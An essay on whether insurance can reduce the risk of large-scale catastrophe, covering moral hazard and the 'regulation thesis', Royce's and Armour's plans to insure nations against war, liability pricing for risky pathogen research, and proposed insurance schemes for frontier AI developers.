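# Can insurance change behaviour enough to prevent large-scale technological catastrophe?

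## What insurance does and how it could prevent a disaster

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer agrees to pay for another party's losses in return for a fee. Its ordinary purpose is to spread losses, so that many people pay a little and none of them faces ruin. Since 1914, when the American philosopher Josiah Royce proposed mutual insurance among nations, various writers have also wanted to use it to prevent disasters. They propose that states, laboratories or companies carry insurance against the disasters they could cause, in the hope that insurers, with their own money at stake, would make those they insure more careful.

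Using insurance to prevent disasters matters most for technologies whose worst accidents would cost more than their makers own, but the losses from such accidents could also far exceed the cover available. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even by combining several policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI systems. That company's scenario for an AI catastrophe, reported in PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, involves around $100 billion of direct damage and wider losses that could run to trillions. The maximum cover would meet only about a fifth of the direct damage. After a disaster that killed everyone, there would be nobody to pay or receive a claim. So if insurance helps with events of this size, it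 has to do so by making them less likely.

### The terms of an insurance contract

A hypothetical laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost its neighbours $50 million. It buys a policy with a deductible of $1 million, which is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, and a limit of $30 million, which is the most that the insurer will pay. If the accident happens, the laboratory pays $1 million, the insurer pays $30 million, and the laboratory still owes $19 million.

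The insurer's expected payment is a thousandth of $30 million, or $30,000 a year. The premium, or price of the policy, has to be somewhat higher to cover the insurer's costs. Buyers accept the mark-up because they prefer a small certain loss to the risk of a large one. The law professor Kenneth Abraham treats this preference as central to insurance in *Risk Aversion, Insurance Insurance, and the Limits of Regulation* (2015). An insurer with thousands of such policies can predict its total payments fairly well, even though it cannot tell which policyholder will have the accident. Without data on that total, Abraham writes, selling insurance is closer to gambling.

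The laboratory has bought liability insurance, which covers what it must pay to people it has harmed. Fire insurance on its building would cover only its own loss. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named kind of loss from cover. Trout thinks it almost certain that the policies AI companies held in 2025 excluded war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which together make up much of what most people would call a catastrophe.

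Some insurers have outside shareholders, while a mutual insurer is owned by its policyholders, who share each other's losses. The operators of American nuclear plants have a mutual insurer. Insurers also buy insurance for themselves, called reinsurance. The laboratory's insurer might keep the first $10 million of its share of the loss and pay a reinsurer to cover the other $20 million.

Governments sometimes backstop private insurance by promising public money for losses past a certain size. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion, and insurers then restricted terrorism cover until governments provided backstops, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. The United States now has its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, and Britain has the older Pool Re. For nuclear accidents, the Paris Convention, a treaty on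 nuclear liability, adds public money to private cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the layers as at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million at the national level and €300 million from the treaty states together. R Street (2016), a think tank writing about cyber risk, asked whether such a backstop would crowd out private insurers or make everyone less careful.

### Moral hazard, adverse selection and the judgment-proof problem

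Moral hazard is the loss of incentive to take care once someone else will pay for the loss. Concern about it is older than liability insurance. Abraham (2005), in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*, traces it through nineteenth-century law, when American courts doubted whether people should be allowed to insure against their own negligence. An 1823 treatise warned that such contracts could only injure the community. An English court had said in 1814 that insuring against one's own wrongful acts would be illegal, but it made an exception where the policyholders were also the insurers. Liability insurance reached the United States from Britain in the 1880s, at first for employers, and the courts came to accept it. By then they had recognised that an insurer can charge a riskier business more. Abraham finds that reformers, who cared mainly about compensating victims, paid little attention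 to this point for decades.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest parties to buy cover and the safest to stay out. An insurer that cannot tell the two apart must charge both the same price. The safe ones find this poor value and leave, and the price rises for those who remain. The same may happen with AI. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, tended to report more interest in cover.

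A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the damage it could cause. Bankruptcy caps its loss, and its victims and other creditors bear the rest, so damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it. This is the main reason to think that insurance could make such a company safer. If it must buy cover, and the premium rises and falls with its risk, it pays every year for harm that would otherwise fall on others, which economists call internalising the risk.

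A company has no reason to voluntarily buy more cover than its assets are worth, since it would be paying to protect assets it does not have. The usual proposal is therefore an insurance mandate, a law that forbids an activity to anyone without a stated amount of cover. Trout (2024) recommended one for developers of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear power, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*.

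### How an insurer can alter conduct

Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (2013) sorts the ways liability insurers influence their customers into seven categories. In 2012, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compiled a longer list, which they condensed for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Most of the examples here come from Ben-Shahar and Logue.

- Risk-based pricing sets each policyholder's premium by that policyholder's own risk. Suppose a filter costing $5,000 a year would halve the invented laboratory's chance of an accident. The insurer's expected payment falls by $15,000, and any discount between those two sums leaves both sides better off. Car insurers have often taken 20 percent off for a hidden transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars.
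- Conditions of cover oblige the policyholder to take a precaution or follow a safety code. Property insurers sometimes require stricter building standards than the local authority does.
- Inspection lets the insurer check what it has priced. Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill disposes of its waste.
- Insurers give advice and pay for safety research. Product liability insurers review designs and warnings, and American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models.
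- Refusal of cover bites hardest where the law, or a lender, demands insurance. The insurer then decides who may carry on the activity at all.
- Refusal of claims punishes dishonesty after the fact. An insurer can cancel a policy if the holder lied on the application in a way that mattered, and it saves money by investigating closely only those applicants who later claim.
- Lobbying for stricter rules reaches people outside the contract. Car insurers pressed for compulsory airbags.

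Insurers use some of these tools more than others. Baker and Swedloff report that nearly all insurers price by risk and choose whom to accept, while fewer offer services to prevent losses. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million. This is a mildly encouraging sign that insurers would supervise dangerous technologies.

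A liability insurer's interests also differ from the public's. The insurer saves the same money whether its customer avoids an accident or only avoids the blame, for instance by destroying records of its negligence. Trout, who broadly favours regulation by insurance, considers this the most severe way such regulation can fail. A careful company's liability insurance also does not restrain somebody else who sets out to do harm.

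### The regulation thesis and its baseline

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that competition gives insurers a reason to reduce risk, because an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium and win customers. In their Cato Institute article they add that once the customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss prevented. They also argue that insurers often know more about risk than government agencies do and, unlike agencies, lose money when they misjudge it. Insurance can therefore reduce moral hazard instead of creating it, and governments might hand over part of the work of safety regulation to insurers.

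They concede that insurers are not always the better regulators and that an insurer's interests can differ from society's. Avraham and Porat (2023), in *The Dark Side of Insurance*, argue that although each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer, insurers as a group need risk to persist and may act to preserve it.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, gave the name "regulation thesis" to the claim that insurers reduce harm below what it would have been without insurance. They think the claim is far too optimistic. They accept that insurers work to contain moral hazard, but moral hazard is carelessness that insurance itself causes, so containing it only offsets harm that insurance created. They object in particular to the usual practice of listing deductibles among insurers' tools, because a deductible is just a part of the loss that nobody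 has insured. Trout accepts this point but argues that even a small deductible can change behaviour out of proportion to its size.

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that competition pushes insurers towards prevention. An insurer that spends money on making a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can offer a lower premium because it hasn't paid for the improvement.

 

The disagreement is about the baseline. Compared with having no insurance, insurers prevent accidents only if they do more than offset the carelessness their own cover causes. Suppose an industry has ten accidents a year without insurance. Its firms buy generous cover, nobody supervises them, and they become less careful, so the number rises to fourteen. Their insurers then begin inspections, which reduce it to eleven. The insurers can truthfully report that inspection prevented three accidents a year, but there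 is still one more than there would have been without insurance.

Ben-Shahar and Logue mostly compare insurers with government agencies to see which regulates better. This comparison leaves out what would happen without insurance. A discount for smoke detectors shows that an insurer is trying to reduce fires, but not that insured houses burn less often than uninsured ones. In an admiring review, *Insurance as Safety Regulator*, Sharkey (2012) noted that some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's claims "still await empirical testing".

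Trout defines the net regulatory effect of insurance as the harm that insurers prevent minus the harm that moral hazard adds, compared with having no insurance. The effect can be positive only if firms would otherwise take too little care. They might do so because they couldn't pay the damages they would owe, are overconfident, are racing a competitor, or expect a government rescue. Trout expects these problems to be worst for rare catastrophes that strike outsiders, since customers will punish the maker of a product that injures them but have less reason to act for strangers. If that is right, catastrophes are where insurers could prevent the most harm, although they are also the losses insurers most want to exclude.

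### Evidence about disasters that have rarely happened

The largest accidents are too rare for counting them to show reliably whether insurance works. Suppose a hundred laboratories each run the one-in-a-thousand annual risk described above. Over twenty years one would expect two accidents, or one if compulsory insurance had halved the risk. But the chance of no accidents in that time would be about one in seven without the insurance and more than one in three with it, so twenty years without an accident would be only weak evidence that the insurance had worked.

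Economists can use theory to work out when insurance should make firms more or less careful, even for an event with no precedent, but their conclusions are reliable only if their assumptions about what firms want and what insurers can observe are right. Researchers can test some of those assumptions in experiments that give insurance to some people and withhold it from others. The stakes in these experiments are small, though, and the subjects are usually individuals rather than company boards.

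Statistical studies observe real policyholders, but they need many losses to count, so they cover things like car crashes and leaking tanks. Applying their results to catastrophes requires a further argument, because a precaution that stops small leaks may do nothing about a rare explosion. Interviews with insurers show whether they inspect, advise and refuse cover in practice. Interviews are better at refuting the regulation thesis than confirming it, because an insurer that never checks its customers' precautions can hardly have improved them, but even frequent checks may have changed nothing.

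Case histories are the evidence closest to the disasters in question, but they do not show what would have happened without insurance. The operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant already had liability insurance at the time of its major reactor accident in 1979. Sceptics can fairly cite this against insurers, but Trout says it is very hard to judge how many such accidents would have happened without them. Government inspectors also worked in the industry, so it is hard to isolate the insurers' share of any improvement. There are even fewer cases of insurance between states. The young AI insurance market can show which risks insurers accept and what they demand in return, but there has been no catastrophe to check the results against.

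A premium can reward a precaution only if the insurer has thought of the accident, so past pricing offers some indirect evidence of whether insurance could prevent a disaster. Where loss records are thin, insurers model how a disaster would unfold, as they do for hurricanes and nuclear plants. Trout concludes from four case studies that insurers do fairly well at pricing risks they have identified, even very uncertain ones such as nuclear power. They did badly with terrorism before 2001 and with business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic, both of which caught them unprepared. Governments and financial markets did not foresee the September 11 attacks or the long lockdowns either.

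## Plans to insure nations against war

When the First World War was barely a month old, Royce (1914) proposed in *War and Insurance* that nations insure one another against disasters, and eventually against war itself. As far as he knew, nobody had suggested insurance between nations before. He wrote the lecture in under four weeks, called the plan tentative, and invited others to revise it. The philosopher Leslie Armour (1992) took up the invitation in *Josiah Royce and The World Order*, by which time nuclear weapons had increased the possible loss.

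### Dangerous pairs and the third party

Royce thought any relationship between just two parties is unstable, even when both mean well. Two friends in eager conversation interrupt each other because each wants to be heard. Small conflicts like this wear down affection, and once dislike appears, each friend notices it in the other and returns it. Nations had so far dealt with one another mainly in pairs, as trade rivals or as lender and borrower, and he considered this the deepest reason war persisted.

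A third party can steady such a pair if its job is to bring the other two together. Royce, who took the idea from the logician Charles Peirce, called this group of three a "community of interpretation". A judge plays this role for two litigants, and a banker for lenders and borrowers. In insurance, one person takes a risk, and the insurer promises to compensate a second person, such as a creditor or an heir, who would suffer if it went badly. An insurer can do this safely only by covering many risks at once, so it links more people than a banker does.

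He also considered whether the other trios could prevent war. He thought that angry nations ignored arbitration because they felt no loyalty to the court or to one another, and he doubted that an international army could inspire its soldiers as their own countries did. He expected bankers to go on lending for wars as long as nations could pay the interest. Insurance could start with routine business that offended nobody's honour, and he hoped that the habit of keeping insurance agreements would slowly create the loyalty that arbitration lacked.

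This theory is the weakest part of the plan. The trios that Royce admired mostly worked inside countries, where courts and police could enforce contracts. The war of 1914 also involved many nations at once, though Armour reasonably replies that the alliances had left almost everyone with only two sides to choose between. But he concedes that a mediator can become a party to the quarrel. Banks that grow powerful may end up controlling the people they serve, and governments then have to regulate them, but no world government exists to regulate an international insurer.

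### A fund with no army

Under Royce's plan, member nations would pay into a common fund held by an international board of trustees. The trustees would be financial experts who met in public. They would have no army, no territory and no part in diplomacy. They would interpret the insurance policies themselves, and no nation could appeal. Royce justified this by saying that an honest trustee is much easier to find than a trustworthy politician, or an unprejudiced judge in a heated dispute. A dissatisfied nation could give notice, leave and collect the surrender value of its policy, as with life insurance.

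The fund would first cover losses that had little to do with war, such as earthquakes, epidemics, famines, hurricanes and accidents at sea. These strike different countries in different years, so an actuary with enough records could price them. States have since formed disaster pools that resemble this part of the plan. The first war risk on his list was the destruction of private property owned by people from neutral countries, which was common in war. The trustees would then gradually extend cover to more of the costs that war imposed on the members themselves.

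Royce expected the trustees to study what caused these losses and try to reduce them, but he gave them only moral influence. They would have lacked the two tools that most insurers rely on, pricing by risk and choosing whom to accept. A nation's cover would depend on how much it had deposited, and he did not propose charging a quarrelsome nation more than a peaceful one. Any sovereign state could join at any time, even one already at war. The trustees also could not tell a government how to use a payment.

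He knew the fund would need an enormous amount of money at the start, and he proposed to get it from the losers of the war. The winners would demand a single indemnity from all the defeated nations together, put all of it into the fund under the formal care of Switzerland or Sweden, and invite every state to join, including those that had just paid. This would at least have kept the money out of preparations for the next war, but it required the winners to give up their spoils at the moment of victory, before the scheme had made anyone loyal to other nations. The victors instead claimed reparations for themselves.

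### The rule against paying aggressors

Three rules would apply once the fund covered war. A nation that committed the "first act of war" would receive nothing for the costs of that war. If a conqueror extinguished a member nation and the trustees recognised no successor, its rights and deposits would pass to the common fund. If a victor forced a defeated nation to sign over its insurance money, the trustees would pay neither.

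Armour thinks the first of these rules would be a massive deterrent on its own. But the rule only prevents insurance from subsidising an attack, and leaves a government with as much reason to attack as it had without insurance. Suppose a government expects to gain $100 billion by seizing a neighbour's territory, at a cost of $40 billion. It expects to come out $60 billion ahead whether it has no insurance or a policy that never pays aggressors, because the policy would also pay it nothing if it stayed at peace. Abraham and Schwarcz make the same complaint about counting deductibles as a way of reducing harm.

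A frightened government is in a different position. Suppose it is sure that war is coming, and expects to lose $40 billion if it strikes first and $60 billion if it waits for its rival to strike. Without insurance, it strikes. If insurance would pay half the costs of a nation that was attacked, waiting would cost it only $30 billion, so it waits. If its rival makes the same calculation, there may be no war. Royce doesn't separate these two cases, but the second is a much better argument for his rule. However, a nation that can recover half its costs if attacked can also better afford to provoke an attack.

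The plan then depends on the trustees' ability to say who started a war. Royce admitted in a note that he did not know how to define a first act of war in general terms. He thought any similar rule would do, provided it cancelled the cover of a nation that voluntarily did something experience had shown to lead to war. He also insisted that the trustees would be making a financial decision, not judging who was in the right, but I doubt any government would have seen it that way.

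Armour describes cases where it is hard to decide who should be compensated. One country may fire the first shot because another has provoked it or illegally cut off its food. If a soldier shoots a border guard and the guard's country replies with an atomic bomb, it is not clear that the soldier's country should lose all compensation, or that the guard's country deserves any. Armour would send such disputes to the World Court or a new tribunal, but he expects governments to start fighting over who sits on whichever court decides them. He thinks they leave the World Court's appointments alone now largely because they can ignore its judgments.

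The rules on conquest would have had a smaller effect. A conqueror could not loot money that a nation had placed with the trustees, but it could still take the land, the factories and the taxes. If a country had $200 billion of property and $2 billion in the fund, the rule would protect one percent of the prize. This protection would come partly at the victim's expense, because a nation forced to sign away its rights would lose them altogether.

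### The objections that Royce expected

In his introduction, Royce answered the objections he thought most obvious. One was that a fund with no army to defend it would invite seizure. He replied that the trustees could invest the money in so many countries that nobody could take it all without conquering every member. Only the board as a whole could release the money, so an invader who imprisoned or executed individual trustees would gain nothing.

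This deals with an invading army, but a government can also take money already inside its borders. In a speech printed in the proceedings of the American Peace Congress (1915), David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, said that governments on the European continent were pressing insurers and savings banks to lend them their reserves. He also reported an estimate that the war had halved the market value of insurers' investments in Europe. A fund that insured against war would therefore have lost much of its money just as the claims arrived. Spreading investments across countries would have helped, but less than Royce supposed, because the war reached so many of the countries where the fund could have invested.

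He plainly stated the moral hazard objection, that a nation insured against the costs of war may be readier to fight. He called his three rules "at least a partial answer", which is about right. They keep the fund from rewarding an aggressor, but they do nothing about a nation that lets a quarrel grow because it expects to be paid if the other side attacks. The rules also don't address peacetime losses. A government with famine insurance has less reason to store grain, and the trustees could not make it do so.

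The third objection came from a colleague who was an authority on insurance. He said that strong nations would prefer to insure themselves, and that a scheme joined only by weak nations would achieve little. Royce answered that even a few weak nations would learn to cooperate by insuring one another, and that others would join as the business grew. He also tried to find something a strong nation would want from the scheme. For example, the United States could easily afford to compensate injured workers, but differences between state laws and the limits of the Constitution made a national programme difficult. He thought Congress could avoid some of these difficulties by buying a policy from the international board and distributing the proceeds.

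The colleague had the stronger argument. A reason for the United States to buy accident insurance is not a reason for it to avoid war, and Congress would still have had to decide who received the money. A pool of weak nations might well have helped its members after earthquakes, but it would have had no influence over the governments whose decisions led to the war of 1914.

The size of the losses was a further difficulty. Jordan quoted an estimate by Edgar Crammond, the secretary of the Liverpool Stock Exchange, that the first year of the war would cost $46 billion, including $17 billion in cash. By Jordan's figures, prewar national debts totalled about $30 billion, and all the property in Germany had been worth $48 billion in 1906. Paying even half of that year's cost would have taken $23 billion. The members could hardly have shared such a loss, because in 1915 most of the richest potential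 members were losing money at the same time.

### How contemporaries and later writers received the plan

Jordan quoted Royce with approval on the tendency of insurance to promote peace, but he did not take up the idea of an international fund. He wanted existing insurers to protect themselves. He said they could afford a thousand skilled observers to watch for the people and interests pushing countries towards war, and that a few dozen good detectives might save finance a billion dollars.

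Jordan's speech is awkward for Royce, who had predicted that an insurer with war losses to pay would acquire a businesslike interest in preventing wars. Private insurers already had such an interest in 1914, because war killed the young men whom life insurers regarded as their best risks and ruined the insurers' investments. Yet Jordan said that business had always treated war with "a stupid fatalism". Insurers protected themselves through their contracts instead. Some life policies became invalid in wartime, and others automatically paid less once the holder joined the army. Any insurer that paid for peace work would also have benefited its competitors, so each had a reason to leave the work to others.

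That same month, insurers held a World's Insurance Congress in San Francisco with delegates from more than a hundred organisations. The National Insurance Council's *History and Proceedings of the World's Insurance Congress* (1917) records resolutions only on taxation, uniform laws and the congress itself. Peace campaigners were more interested in force than in insurance. At the American Peace Congress, the former diplomat Francis Loomis presented the League to Enforce Peace, whose members would jointly use economic and military power against any member that went to war before submitting its dispute to a council. Loomis wanted to try every other kind of pressure first, but the League's plan still threatened an aggressor with a new loss, whereas Royce's plan mostly withheld a payment.

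Royce kept working on the idea until the end of his life. His essay "The Possibility of International Insurance" appeared in *The Hope of the Great Community* (1916), a collection that was in press when he died. Few people discussed the plan afterwards. Armour found only brief discussions in the recent literature, including a 1985 biography that seemed to accept that Royce had been too idealistic and a 1988 French study that called the idea very ingenious.

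Legal scholars returned to Royce's *War and Insurance* in 2003, in a symposium published by the *Connecticut Insurance Law Journal*. Baker (2003), in *A 21st Century Symposium on Josiah Royce's War and Insurance*, introduced the collection, and Simon (2003), in *Peace and Insurance*, tried to recover the book's utopian vision. The historian Caley Horan credits Royce with seeing, decades before sociologists did, that insurance can govern people as well as spread their losses. But in *Our Insurance Dystopia*, an extract from her own book published by History News Network, she adds that he failed to foresee the forces that would put so much insurance into private hands. She contrasts his hopes with *Preferred Risk*, a 1955 novel in which an insurance company replaces the world's governments and makes outcasts of the people it will not insure.

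### Armour's premiums for the capacity to do damage

Armour's main change was to base each country's premium on the damage its armed forces could do, so that a country could pay less by cutting its forces. He gave most weight to military organisation and training, because a government can buy weapons quickly but cannot use advanced ones without people already trained to use them. He extended this approach to pollution, where the premium would depend on a country's industries and on how well it could detect leaks before they did harm.

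He rejected discounts for a peaceful record. He wrote that Canadians may find large-scale violence at home unimaginable, but a government with a large army might still mishandle a protest or a boundary dispute. This makes some sense because a change of government can alter a country's intentions much faster than its forces. But without a discount, a country that arms only because it has a dangerous neighbour would pay as much as a neighbour with equal forces, so the premium would discourage defence as well as aggression.

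The effect of such a premium also depends on whether the total bill can fall. Suppose three states have 60, 30 and 10 units of military capacity, and the insurer needs $30 billion a year from them. The table gives each state's bill, in billions of dollars, before and after some of them disarm.

| Situation | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody disarms, total of $30 billion | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
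| First state halves its capacity, total stays at $30 billion | 12.9 | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| First state halves its capacity, total falls to $21 billion | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| All three halve their capacity, total stays at $30 billion | 18.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| All three halve their capacity, total falls to $15 billion | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

If the total premium stays the same, the first state saves about $5.1 billion by halving its forces, and the other two pay that much more between them, even though the first state has become less dangerous. If all three halve their forces, none of them saves anything. A fixed total also gives the strongest state the weakest incentive to disarm. Halving its forces alone cuts the first state's bill by 29 percent, but would cut the third state's by 47 percent. To avoid these problems, the insurer has to charge a fixed price for each unit of capacity, here $300 million,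 and accept less income as the members disarm.

Armour expected premium income to decline as the risk declined. But he said that the early risks would be very great and that the agency would have to amass large sums quickly. It could not let the total fall much in those first years, when its members would be deciding whether disarmament was worthwhile.

The saving may also be too small to change a government's mind. Suppose the first state spends $500 billion a year on its armed forces. Halving them would save about $250 billion without insurance, and even the more generous version of the premium would add only $9 billion to that. A government that keeps its army despite the larger saving is unlikely to disband half of it for another $9 billion. Armour relies on the larger saving when he dismisses moral hazard, arguing that insurance would not make members take more risks because the economic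 advantages of doing without a war machine are so great. But those advantages exist without insurance, and governments have built war machines anyway.

Royce's fund resembled fire insurance, but Armour's premium brings his plan closer to liability insurance. The plan would still pay members for their own losses, but it would set each member's premium by the harm that member could do to others. Lawsuits and insurance mandates push companies to buy liability cover, but a powerful state faces neither. It would pay the highest premium while perhaps having the least reason to fear attack, so it would have good grounds for staying out.

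Armour thought that staying out would become too costly, as it had with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governed much of world commerce. Countries complained about its rules but mostly kept to them. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it was, because a country that left the trade agreement risked losing export markets, whereas a well-armed country would lose little by refusing insurance it did not need.

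His more promising idea was for the agency to invest heavily in poorer countries, while keeping enough in safe assets to pay its claims. He regarded poverty as a major cause of war, so these investments might reduce the risk even if no government responded to its premium. However, a development bank could make the same investments without insurance.

### Nuclear war and the limits of any fund

Armour admitted that a major nuclear war could destroy more than any fund could replace. He considered this a new problem because, in his view, the wars of 1914 would end before consuming more than a fraction of the available wealth. The estimates Jordan quoted suggest the problem was older. A conventional war could already exhaust any fund governments were likely to create, although it would leave survivors and economies that could rebuild.

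His solution was to require every country to destroy its nuclear weapons before joining and to submit to constant inspection afterwards. The scheme would therefore not insure nuclear-armed states. A country that gave up its nuclear weapons to qualify would make the world safer, and in return it could buy cover against smaller wars. That seems a poor trade for a government that believes its weapons prevent those wars. Countries that kept their weapons would pay no premium, so the scheme would put no financial pressure on them.

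One could still charge nations a premium. Suppose that a nuclear war has one chance in a thousand of happening each year and would destroy $50 trillion of property. The expected loss is $50 billion a year, which is a large enough premium for governments to notice. But without investment income the fund would need a thousand years to collect the full amount, and a war could come in the first, so nobody could guarantee that it would pay claims. The premium would in effect be a tax on nuclear arsenals. It could still encourage disarmament, but no institution has the power to impose it on nuclear-armed countries.

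Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Debra Decker took a narrower approach in *Insure to Assure* (2009), which proposes insuring nuclear fuel supplies to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that imports enriched uranium for its reactors may fear that its suppliers will cut it off for political reasons. It can protect itself by building its own enrichment plant, but such a plant can also make material for bombs. Insurance against an interruption in the fuel supply would give the country less reason to build one. The loss is also small enough for an insurer to pay, unlike the loss from a nuclear war. Fuel insurance would do little to dissuade a government that already wanted a bomb, but that government would find it harder to claim that it was enriching uranium only for its reactors.

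## Plans to make dangerous laboratories and AI developers insure

Most of the plans for laboratories and AI developers rely on a government's power to withhold a grant or licence from those that don't insure, whereas nobody can force a nuclear-armed state to buy insurance. The plans are also meant to charge policyholders more if they create more danger for other people, which Royce's fund did not do.

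### Putting a price on pathogen research

In 2012, several groups of researchers made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of such work, known as gain-of-function research, hoped it would help with vaccines and disease surveillance. Opponents feared that an accident would start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The United States paused public funding for the research and commissioned a study from the firm Gryphon Scientific, which estimated the risk of accidents numerically but could not quantify the benefits.

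In *Beyond risk-benefit analysis*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie (2016) proposed that a project's budget should include the cost of the damage it could be expected to do, as estimated by somebody independent. Grant panels would still judge the scientific benefits, but a dangerous experiment would need to promise more than a safe one to be worth funding. They suggested two ways to set the price. A law could make laboratories liable for accidents even when they had not been negligent, and require them to insure against the claims. Alternatively, a state body could estimate the expected damage and charge the laboratory directly.

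Many universities currently insure themselves, which means they pay for their own accidents. They can cover a technician's illness this way, but not an epidemic. The proposal to require liability insurance began with notes posted online in October 2014, *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences*, which used the example of the foot-and-mouth virus that escaped from a British laboratory in 2007. The peer-reviewed version, *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), attributes the escape to badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any one party had been negligent, so the government, farmers and shoppers bore the cost. An earlier foot-and-mouth outbreak, in 2001, had cost £8 billion. In the discussion under the 2014 notes, their author put the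 possible liabilities from dangerous research at billions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of billions.

Farquhar and colleagues would estimate the odds of a pandemic by breaking it into steps, using laboratory records to estimate how often accidents happen and disease models to estimate how likely they are to spread. Suppose a laboratory has a 1-in-500 chance each year of infecting a worker, one such infection in ten spreads outside the building, and one in twenty of those becomes a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic each year. If the pandemic would kill a million people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year. The state body would price these deaths using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to weigh the cost of safety measures against the lives they save. At $10 million a life, the laboratory would owe $100 million a year.

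An insurance premium would be far smaller than the state's charge. No insurer could pay for a million deaths, so the paper proposes capping liability at a fixed sum for the whole industry. If the cap were $10 billion, the insurer in this example would expect to pay only $100,000 a year, a thousandth of the expected harm. Better protective equipment that halved the chance of infection would save the laboratory $50 million a year under the state's charge, but only about $50,000 a year in premiums. The paper acknowledges that a cap leaves part of the worst risk unpriced, but argues that a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. The example suggests that this argument depends heavily on how high the cap is. However, few grants could cover the uncapped charge, so it might stop the research altogether.

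The estimates would be rough. Nobody can test in advance how well a new virus would spread among people, and tenfold errors at two of the steps would make the price wrong by a factor of a hundred. The authors reply that a rough number is better than an unstated guess because people can argue about it openly.

Insurance also depends on tracing the harm to a laboratory. If terrorists used a published paper to make a virus, a court might never connect the virus to the laboratory behind the paper. Gryphon's study found that the risk of deliberate misuse was at least as large as the risk of accidents, so compulsory insurance could leave half the risk or more uncovered. The state's charge would cover misuse as well, but a state assessor loses no money if the charge is wrong and may give way to political pressure.

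Three practical details could undo the incentive:

- The authors want governments to increase research budgets to make up for the new cost. This works if the money goes to the life sciences as a whole. If funders reimbursed each laboratory's own premium, no laboratory would gain by reducing it.
- Laboratories might hide accidents to keep their premiums down. The authors suggest forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a reported accident, but this would stop insurers from using some of their best evidence of carelessness.
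- Research might move to countries without the rule. The authors suggest that leading journals could demand proof of insurance. They also cite a 2012 survey of 127 journals, none of which reported ever having refused a paper on biosecurity grounds, although checking a certificate is easier than judging whether a paper is dangerous.

The 2017 paper acknowledged that no functioning market for this insurance existed, because the losses were too large and there were too few customers to cover the cost of modelling those losses. It suggested that governments could subsidise the models. Pielke's *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research* later proposed a stricter version, in which governments would allow risky pandemic research only if private insurers would cover it. Without a market, that rule would ban the research, and insurers might refuse cover only because the business was too small to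 be worth their effort.

### Seven designs for frontier AI

The plans for AI mostly concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models. Trout's 2024 paper on liability proposed compulsory insurance up to a cap, and its companion, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), proposed that the government cover losses above it. *Reinsuring AI* (2025) combined private insurers, an industry pool and the government in one scheme. Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) would make a developer's rivals pay any damages left unpaid. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil proposed passing risk to bond investors. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil wanted insurers to take the role that pending bills give to auditors. Trout's paper of December 2025 proposed a narrower insurance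 mandate than his first.

| Design | Who takes part | Amount | Liability rule | Who pays above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability, Trout | Frontier developers | Up to a cap, with little gained above about $200 billion | Strict, and on the developer alone | A separate government scheme |
| Government indemnity, Trout | Developers above a computing threshold | A fee for each training run, set by expected harm | Strict, and on the developer alone | The government, from the start |
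| Three tiers, *Reinsuring AI* | Frontier developers | Private cover, plus a pool for recurring smaller losses | Developer's liability | Federal reinsurance |
| Shared liability, Friedman | All frontier developers | Whatever the developer at fault cannot pay | Any | Its rivals, by riskiness |
| Catastrophe bonds, AI Frontiers | Frontier developers, by choice or by law | $350–500 million at first for the whole industry | Any | The developer, as far as it can |
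| Insurers as auditors, Weil | AI developers | A minimum set by the government | Liability with no legal shield | Rivals or a public backstop |
| Narrow mandate, Trout | A few leading developers | About $2 billion or more each | Preferably strict | The developer, unless the law caps liability |

Some of these designs could work together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) expects the largest AI risks to need a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. It estimates that more than 80 percent of deployments use models from three providers, so one failure could produce claims from many customers at once.

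### A cap on liability, and the losses above it

Trout would make AI developers strictly and exclusively liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Strict liability means a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took reasonable care. Exclusive liability means victims can sue only the developer, not the businesses that used the model. Trout took the combination from nuclear power. Making one party liable reduces legal costs and lets insurers use all the money they are willing to risk to cover that party.

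Trout argues that a liability cap set well above a developer's wealth, and backed by compulsory insurance, would expose it to more liability than it faces in practice now, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. This is his answer to the objection that a cap would let developers ignore any harm above it. He also thinks that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would lead developers to do less work without making them more careful in the work they did.

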